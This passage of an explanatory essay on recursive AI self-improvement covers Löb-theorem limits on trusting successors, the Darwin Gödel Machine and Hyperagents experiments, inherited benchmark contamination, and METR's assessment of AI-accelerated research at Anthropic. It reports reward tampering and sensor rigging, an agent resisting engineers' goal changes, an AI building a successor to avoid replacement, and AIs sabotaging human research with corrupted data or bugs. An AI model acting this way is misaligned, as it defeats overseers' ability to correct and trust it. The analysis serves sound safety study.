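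The agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can trust one that uses T₂, which can trust one that uses T₁. An agent using T₀ can't approve any successor of this kind. For everyday purposes T₃ and T₂ are nearly the same, so each step does little harm. But an agent that starts at T₁₀₀ gets only a hundred rewrites, which would soon run out at the pace Goldstein imagines, with seconds between innovations.

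Schmidhuber's machine faces the same difficulty whenever the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites being good. He says that one proof covers them all, since the machine switches only if the change is good for every change that follows. But the proof would have to establish exactly that, and Löb's theorem is a reason to expect that the machine often couldn't find such a proof. Small changes may avoid this difficulty. The machine can compare the old and new versions without first proving that its axioms are sound if the new one would approve exactly the same later rewrites, only sooner.

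### Partial remedies

Much of the work on this problem came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who treat an agent's reasoning about its future versions as a safety problem in its own right. They argue that if an intelligence explosion is possible, the first version's reasoning has to be reliable.

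As one remedy, Fallenstein proposed replacing the numbered theories with a single theory containing an unspecified number κ. Each time an agent trusts a successor, κ falls by one, but because κ is unspecified, the successor's theory looks just like the original. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors when they can prove some convenient facts about their environment, and that causal graphs with a particular structure satisfy this condition. These results show that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out every self-approving agent, but they apply to environments much tidier than an office or a power grid.

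An agent whose theory lets it trust its own proofs too readily can fail in a different way, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point. It may prove that its successor will press it, and so leave the button alone. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yampolskiy describes a version for self-improvement, in which making a change now is exactly as good as making it later, so the system delays forever. Schmidhuber's original rule would allow that delay, because it requires switching to be strictly better than waiting. He also offers a relaxed rule that lets the system switch when the two are equally good.

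Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99% confident in its successor's conclusions hasn't asserted that everything it can prove is true. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which each statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

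A logical inductor comes to trust its future self. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now. It also comes to believe that its axioms won't produce a contradiction within any given length of proof, although it can't prove that they never will. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to trust the successor's decisions. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* lists a post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

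In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study whether an agent would want to change how it makes decisions. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. They consider agents that choose whatever action they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and prove that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent is rewarded or punished only for what it does, not for how it thinks. Another is that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to press red the other time will press red this time too, and would gain by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption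 that rules this out "bold and unjustifiable", since it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

### Which agents would change their own goals

A program could trust its own reasoning perfectly and still choose to rewrite itself into a different program. Standard models of rational action are of little use for understanding this choice. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, these models treat the agent as separate from its environment, so nothing the agent does can alter the agent.

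Tom Everitt and colleagues removed that separation in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They found that the outcome depends on how an agent evaluates the future. A cleaning robot might, for example, earn one point for each clean room but have access to a button that would rewrite its scoring to award a thousand points for doing nothing.

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever scoring it will have then. It presses the button.
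- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present scoring, but predicts its later actions as though the button would not affect them. It sees no difference between pressing and not pressing, so it may press by accident.
- A realistic agent judges by its present scoring and also predicts that it would stop cleaning once the scoring changed. It leaves the button alone.

A Gödel machine belongs with the realistic agents because Schmidhuber allows it to change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues' result applies to ideal agents that correctly predict the effects of their own modifications, but a real system could be realistic in intention and still predict those effects wrongly.

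A machine can also preserve its goal without preserving what people meant by it. Schmidhuber's sample axiom gives 3 points when two input bits are 11. A machine that rigged its own sensor to send 11 forever would be pursuing exactly the goal in its axioms. He notes that if endlessly repeating one simple action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. An agent that refuses to change its own goal has the same reason to stop an engineer from changing it, so a mistake in the goal is harder to correct than it would be in a less stable agent.

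### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

Good assumes that a machine able to design a better one will do so. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry that a more capable AI might have different goals from theirs and push them aside, and Salib argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI has the same reason to worry. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, without assuming that it feels anything.

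Salib gives the example of AI₁, which people trained to make paper clips and which is considering building AI₂. If it gives AI₂ a different goal, the two will compete for resources. If it copies its own training objective, they may still compete, because each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. A single shared objective doesn't solve the problem either, because a system may learn a different goal from the one it was trained on. Salib cites an AI that earned rewards for opening chests in an environment with more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including the useless ones. Similarly, AI₁ may have come to value bending metal, while AI₂ finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value that. AI₂ would then be a failure by AI₁'s standards. To prevent this, AI₁ would have to find its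 own learned goals among billions of weights and transfer them to AI₂, which human researchers can't yet do.

What happens then depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Salib thinks AIs will gain them in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

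Even a small risk per step adds up. If each of the 49 generations in Chalmers's example has an independent 1% chance of losing the original goal, the chance of losing it by the end is about 39%. Yampolskiy similarly argues that software errors can pass unnoticed from version to version until they distort the system's judgement of its successors.

Salib's argument is strongest for a system that would have to train a successor from scratch. An AI would take much less risk by getting faster chips, writing itself better tools, or running copies that it deletes after one task. Salib replies that building chips takes visible work in the physical world, and that a mind running far faster might develop different priorities. He also argues that copies would compete, since an AI trained on its own results will probably have goals that refer to itself. This last argument is less convincing for today's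 models. Developers train many running copies of a model at once and use all their results to update one shared set of weights, so it isn't obvious that "itself" would mean a single copy. A modern system could also get much of its improvement from its scaffold, without changing the weights that hold its goals.

Rivals weaken the argument further. Suppose an AI values carrying on at 1, a successor that shares its goals at 3, and a successor that doesn't at 0. It should build a successor only if the chance that the successor will share its goals is above one third. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that people will soon replace the AI with a model that has other goals, and that building a successor could avoid this. Carrying on is then worth 0.4, and a 14% chance of shared goals is enough. Salib recognises that arms races are a problem, but thinks AIs might cooperate better than people by showing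 each other their code, or because there would be few of them. Showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, as he concedes, and an AI that could read goals out of weights would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

Training may also change an AI without its choosing to change. The standard formula for updating a network's weights doesn't include whether the network approves. Companies decide when to train the next model, and current models help them do it. AI has kept improving past the ability of an average person, which counts against Salib's forecast. This is weaker evidence against his argument, which covers only changes that an AI chooses for itself. He also suggests that AIs might block human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, which could save people from building something worse. An AI that did so would already be beyond human authority, even if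 it never improved itself.

### Copies that disagree

Everything so far has assumed that a self-improving AI remains one agent. *God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, rejects that assumption in arguing against the "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agent or authority that controls the world. The essay argues that a large system has to divide its work, and that each part then acquires its own interests, as the branches of an army do. When the system is unsure which of two technologies is better, it may have to build both, and they will compete for resources. With no outside enemy to unite them, the parts would start fighting each other, and an AI's data centres in the western and eastern United States could end up in armed conflict.

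The comparison with armies and states is suggestive, but two copies of a program can check that their weights are identical, while soldiers can't inspect each other's minds. Even so, identical weights don't guarantee agreement, because copies with different memories and instructions behave differently. Theorems like those of Gödel and Löb limit what a system can prove about itself. The essay is wrong to claim that they show unified agency to be impossible in a wide range of cases, because a system may be stable without proving anything, as a thermostat is when it keeps the same target temperature for decades.

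Even if the essay is right about division, people would not necessarily regain control. Copies that conflict with each other could be just as far beyond human authority as a single agent, and holding anyone responsible would be harder because a court would first have to establish which copy did what and on whose behalf.

### What a human approver can verify

A person deciding whether to release a new AI is in much the same position as AI₁, and Demski and colleagues treat the two cases as versions of one problem. They say that one agent trusts another when it would not choose to modify the other, given the chance. If the first agent is a person and the second is an AI, the question is when people can justifiably rely on the AI's decisions. If the roles are reversed, the question is whether the AI would let people correct it or shut it down. They add that their theorems are a long way from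 giving practical advice on either question.

Unlike a purely proof-based agent, people can accept a theory T as sound without proving it, as mathematicians do with their axioms. An engineer can therefore approve a successor that uses T when the agent using T can't. But the engineer is assuming that T is sound, and that assumption adds no new information about the successor.

A more general limit seems to threaten any approval process. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a company had a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever delete its activity log. For any program P, the company could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and deletes the log if P finishes. Checking the new program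 would then show whether P ever finishes, but Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that gives the right answer for all programs when testing for such a property. A checker may still give correct answers for many programs and return "unknown" for the rest, and an institution can refuse to approve any program marked "unknown". Yampolskiy, who lists the theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement, overstates it by writing as though testing any arbitrarily chosen program were impossible. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime.

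Engineers have verified particular programs for years, though with great effort. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct took 20 person-years. Bounded model checking is more automatic but proves less. It can show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This limit on input size is the kind of restriction Schmidhuber had in mind.

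Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A small, well-understood program can check a proof that no person could follow, so an approver who trusts that program doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests applying this to programs that modify themselves. If every modification must come with a proof, people can establish facts about the whole system even though its code keeps changing. Oversight could then keep up with a very fast system, because the checker runs at machine speed. Engineers could also know, without reading the new code, that the system never writes outside its own memory.

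The approver still has to understand what has been proved, and someone has to state it formally first. "No memory errors" can be stated exactly, and so can some rules for a scaffold, such as which files it may open or that it must ask before spending money. Exact statements about the weights are much harder. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, for example that altering an image slightly won't change how the network labels it. But nobody knows how to state "this network still has the goals we wanted" formally, so it can't yet be proved.

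## Programs that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

A program can rewrite its own code and test the new version, even if it can't prove the rewrite is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code, but replaced his proofs with scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

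The system consists of coding agents. Each is a language model with frozen weights inside a Python scaffold that the agent can edit. Since editing the scaffold is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system stores its agents in an archive. At the start the archive holds one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has five steps:

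1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks. Children that pass go on to 50 more and, in the main experiment, the best of them go on to another 140.
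5. If the child can still edit code, the system stores it with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The choice of parent is partly random. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours agents that score well, and the second favours agents that the system hasn't used much. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets almost the same weight, 0.047. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, which may lead to better ones.

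Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in six programming languages. On SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-built, open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

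The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering. Later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and replace one passage without overwriting the rest. They tried again if their first attempt had changed nothing except the tests. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly in fees for using the models. It produced a new agent about every four hours on average, far slower than the pace Goldstein imagines.

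### How much of the gain came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot figures here come from the smaller set of tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
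| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent did all the editing, no agent could benefit from having become a better editor, yet the SWE-bench score still reached 39%. So about 19 points of the 30-point gain came from trying many changes and building on the good ones, and only about 11 came from agents getting better at improving themselves. On Polyglot, this kind of search alone accounted for 14 points of the 24-point gain.

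The archive of old versions made a bigger difference than the self-improvement did. Without the archive, one bad rewrite held back every later version, and bad rewrites were common. Only 51% of the agents the full system produced could still do basic code editing. With the archive, the system could tolerate dozens of such failures.

These scores are probably a little high. Test results are noisy, so the best score out of 80 agents is partly luck. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks that had guided the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score comes from 200 tasks that had also guided the search. Still, some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the starting agent, even though its search had not used Polyglot.

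The value of a scaffold also depends on the model inside it. The Polyglot run used OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the *starting* scaffold, it solved 35.6% of the tasks, more than o3-mini solved after 80 rounds of self-modification. The evolved scaffold raised Claude's score by only 1.2 points. On SWE-bench, however, the evolved scaffold raised the same model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. A better scaffold can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, and the release of a better model may immediately improve results more than the whole search did.

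### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the step that suggested what to improve. That step followed instructions that people had written for coding. The method is less reliable on other tasks, because getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own Python code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the improvement step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's starting instruction is just to modify any part of the code. The archive and the rounds of testing stay much the same.

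On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as the older system, although nobody had designed them for coding. Zhang and colleagues then trained them for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. The first was to predict whether a leading AI conference had accepted a given paper, and the second was to write a reward function, the formula that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. The hyperagents practised on making the robot walk forward but were tested on getting its body as high off the ground as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with papers scored by the share of correct predictions and the robot by a task score.

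| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review make the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a program that accepted nearly every paper would get about half of them right. A reviewer program written by other researchers scored 0.630. The robot result is more interesting because the hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump. Rewarding height directly teaches it to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348.

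On both jobs, full hyperagents did about as well as a Darwin Gödel Machine that engineers had customised for the task, with no statistically significant difference between them. Hyperagents didn't need that customisation, which saves labour, but the result isn't evidence that the program had found a way of improving itself that people couldn't have written.

### Whether the gains carried over

To test whether hyperagents had learned how to improve programs in general, Zhang and colleagues gave them a task they had never practised: marking solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze meta agents from the finished runs and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a good marking program.

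The original meta agent made a median improvement of zero, while the experienced ones raised accuracy from 0 to 0.630. When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the meta agent, the improvement was 0.620, compared with 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent. So the procedure for making improvements had carried over, rather than any skill at reviewing papers or training robots. Some of this gain again came from getting the answer format right.

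The experienced meta agents had written themselves a log of past scores and a memory file. In one run, the memory file contained the kind of notes a human engineer would keep. It recorded that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer so far but too harsh, and that version 66 had gone wrong by accepting 94% of papers.

Good's argument requires gains in skill to compound, not just transfer, so that a system with a head start pulls further ahead. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting hyperagents with and without earlier experience keep editing themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics marking. The experienced ones improved faster early on, but they finished at 0.640 and those starting from scratch finished at 0.610, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and they don't claim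 to have shown self-accelerating progress. They suggest that the fixed set of tasks may be limiting improvement, which is possible, though nobody has yet shown that a growing set would fix this.

### What the programs could not change

Both systems rewrote a good deal of code, but people kept control of most of what surrounded it.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable |
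| Procedure for suggesting improvements | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Benchmark and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of rounds and time limits | Set by people | Set by people |
| Decision to run or stop | Made by people | Made by people |

In the side experiment, hyperagents began by choosing parents at random and could rewrite that rule. In every run they soon developed a version of a well-known method for balancing promising options against untried ones. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that letting a program rewrite more of itself makes it better.

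In Koch's terms, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the rules that govern its behaviour, and Hyperagents also changes the procedure for changing those rules. Neither system changes the standard it uses to evaluate changes. An AI that rewrites everything would also have to change that standard and retrain its own weights.

Neither system is beyond human institutions in any of the five senses. One new agent appeared every four hours, so an engineer could read each change before the next one arrived. The scaffold is readable Python and the archive records which agent came from which, although the weights of the underlying models remain opaque. The agents ran in sealed environments with time limits, and named researchers answer for the experiments. The systems were most dependent for their supply, because they ran on models that belonged to other companies. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections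 on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, note that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model behind the original Darwin Gödel Machine is already deprecated. Running that system today requires a different model.

No person approved the individual rewrites, so one part of the popular picture did come true. But people designed the process, monitored it and could look through the records, much as Drexler proposed for automated research.

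AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), came closer to improving the model it runs on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve doesn't edit itself, but it made part of the code for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

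This was a real but weak loop, in which a model helped to shorten the training of its successor. If each generation of Gemini cut the next one's training time by 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time. The saving comes from one component and from the models of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what stronger models could do across the whole of training. It does show why a large percentage gain in one piece of code can make very little difference to the whole system.

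### How a change gets passed on

As in natural selection, a change spreads among these programs if the agents that carry it score well on the benchmark, because high-scoring agents are chosen as parents more often. Anything the benchmark doesn't measure has no effect on that choice. If a rewrite makes an agent better at fixing bugs but also makes its code less secure, its descendants inherit both changes.

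An agent's score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will be like. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by rating each agent on the performance of all its descendants. This improves the search, but the ratings still come from the same benchmark, and such programs sometimes raise their scores without getting better at what the benchmark was meant to measure.

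Whoever supplies the benchmark therefore has a lot of influence over every later version, without touching the agent's code. Roesner and Kohno found that an agent can learn a bad habit from a flawed benchmark, and that its successors can then carry the habit into unrelated work. Whether this happens depends on the model, the scaffold and the kind of flaw. Their paper's title refers to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could be tampered with so that it passed a hidden fault on to later versions of itself.

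Roesner and Kohno found that contamination often persisted after they switched the program to a clean benchmark and let it continue evolving. A clean benchmark removes a fault only if the fault lowers the agent's score, and an agent with a bad habit may pass every test that doesn't check for it. A general security benchmark didn't reliably remove the contamination either. A benchmark that directly penalised the fault, which someone must first identify, reduced it in the Darwin Gödel Machine but didn't eliminate it.

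The original Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to contaminate than Hyperagents. Its human-written instructions were limited to general improvements, and Roesner and Kohno saw contamination only after altering them. They saw it in Hyperagents without changing its prompts. The fixed step that confined the older system to coding had probably also protected it, and Hyperagents lost that protection when the step was made editable. AI review was not a good substitute, since a third system in the study has a panel of AI reviewers check every change, and the panel let the faulty changes through.

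Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could come to evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sealed environments may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. Their experiments don't test these forecasts, because a run of 100 rounds produces few enough versions for people to inspect. They think the main task is to balance the benefits of these systems against how much trust people are willing to place in them, rather than to look for absolute guarantees. Some newer agents leave less room for inspection. Live-SWE-agent, which the survey also covers, rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, so a change can take effect before anyone has tested the new version.

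Auditing can also fail when there is plenty of time. Roesner and Kohno continued evolving one contaminated version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with clean tests. It got a perfect score on those tests, but the fault was still in 28 of its 30 solutions to other tasks. An auditor who relied on the score would have approved it, even though the fault could have been found by reading the scaffold's Python code.

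## AI research done by AI inside a company: Anthropic in 2026

Zhang and colleagues' programs could rewrite their tools but not their weights. Changing the weights means training a new model, which takes a company with a large staff and data centers. At Anthropic, Claude now does much of the staff's work, so each version of Claude helps to build the next. The company has published detailed figures about this, and outside evaluators have spent eleven weeks there trying to measure how much faster its models are improving.

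### What Anthropic disclosed in June

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since counting lines measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them.

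Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain is very unlikely, because AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they work, including for meetings and thinking.

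People are poor judges of their own speed, and experiments that measure it have become harder to run. In an early 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that AI tools made experienced developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial with newer tools gave unreliable results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the trial underestimates how useful it is.

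Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. In one, which Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude speeds up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, the figure that Goldstein misdescribed. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

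In a more ambitious test, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

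Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had chosen. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

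### Research that Claude leads

In September Anthropic proposed a more direct measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It rates the first on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, an AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

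The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was either led by Claude or done by Claude and people together. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. If the second Claude was too generous in both February and August, the figures could still show the direction of change correctly, but they would be a poor guide to whether the true share was 26% or 15%. The share of tasks also doesn't show how much faster the whole company moves.

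### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

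METR's team saw much that outsiders normally don't, including training measurements and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but it could not search Anthropic's systems freely. According to a Korean account, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), the evaluators worked on Anthropic's computers and requested material item by item, and the company refused a few requests it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance.

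METR defines acceleration as the new growth rate divided by the old one. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. That is an acceleration of 1.9, so the last year brought as much progress as nearly two years at the old pace.

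The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

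Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore good, but the public evidence that the speed doubled is much weaker.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. METR explains the problem with invented numbers. Suppose some measure of progress used to double every year, now grows ninefold, and would have tripled without AI. Since tripling twice gives nine, AI has doubled the growth rate:

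log 9 / log 3 = 2

However, growth is about 3.2 times as fast as in the past (log 9 / log 2). Crediting AI with the whole change would exaggerate its effect.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the 14 extra points a year, AI added about 11 of them, and the index would have risen by about 18 points without it. Progress would then have been about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it. This calculation is rough and rests on a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagree on how much credit AI deserves.

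### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding would matter a great deal to anyone planning for an intelligence explosion, but readers can't examine the analysis behind it.

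Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A working method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to a rival, and publishing it could speed up everyone. But that reason would also apply to nearly any good evidence of self-improvement, so the public would learn least when self-improvement was working best. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

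In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that public readers missed a caveat in the private version of the same document, which put the central estimate just below 2 but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but says the models might already have crossed that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has now crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and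 had not seen the unredacted version.

### What it takes to double the pace

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. The figure also seems hard to reconcile with the company improving its models only twice as fast.

Cotra argues that the two numbers fit together. A model's overall capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficiently the software uses that compute. If only the software side speeds up, it has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments, and experiments also use compute. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally:

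software progress = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With compute unchanged, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra therefore puts the speedup in labour at about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to around 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace.

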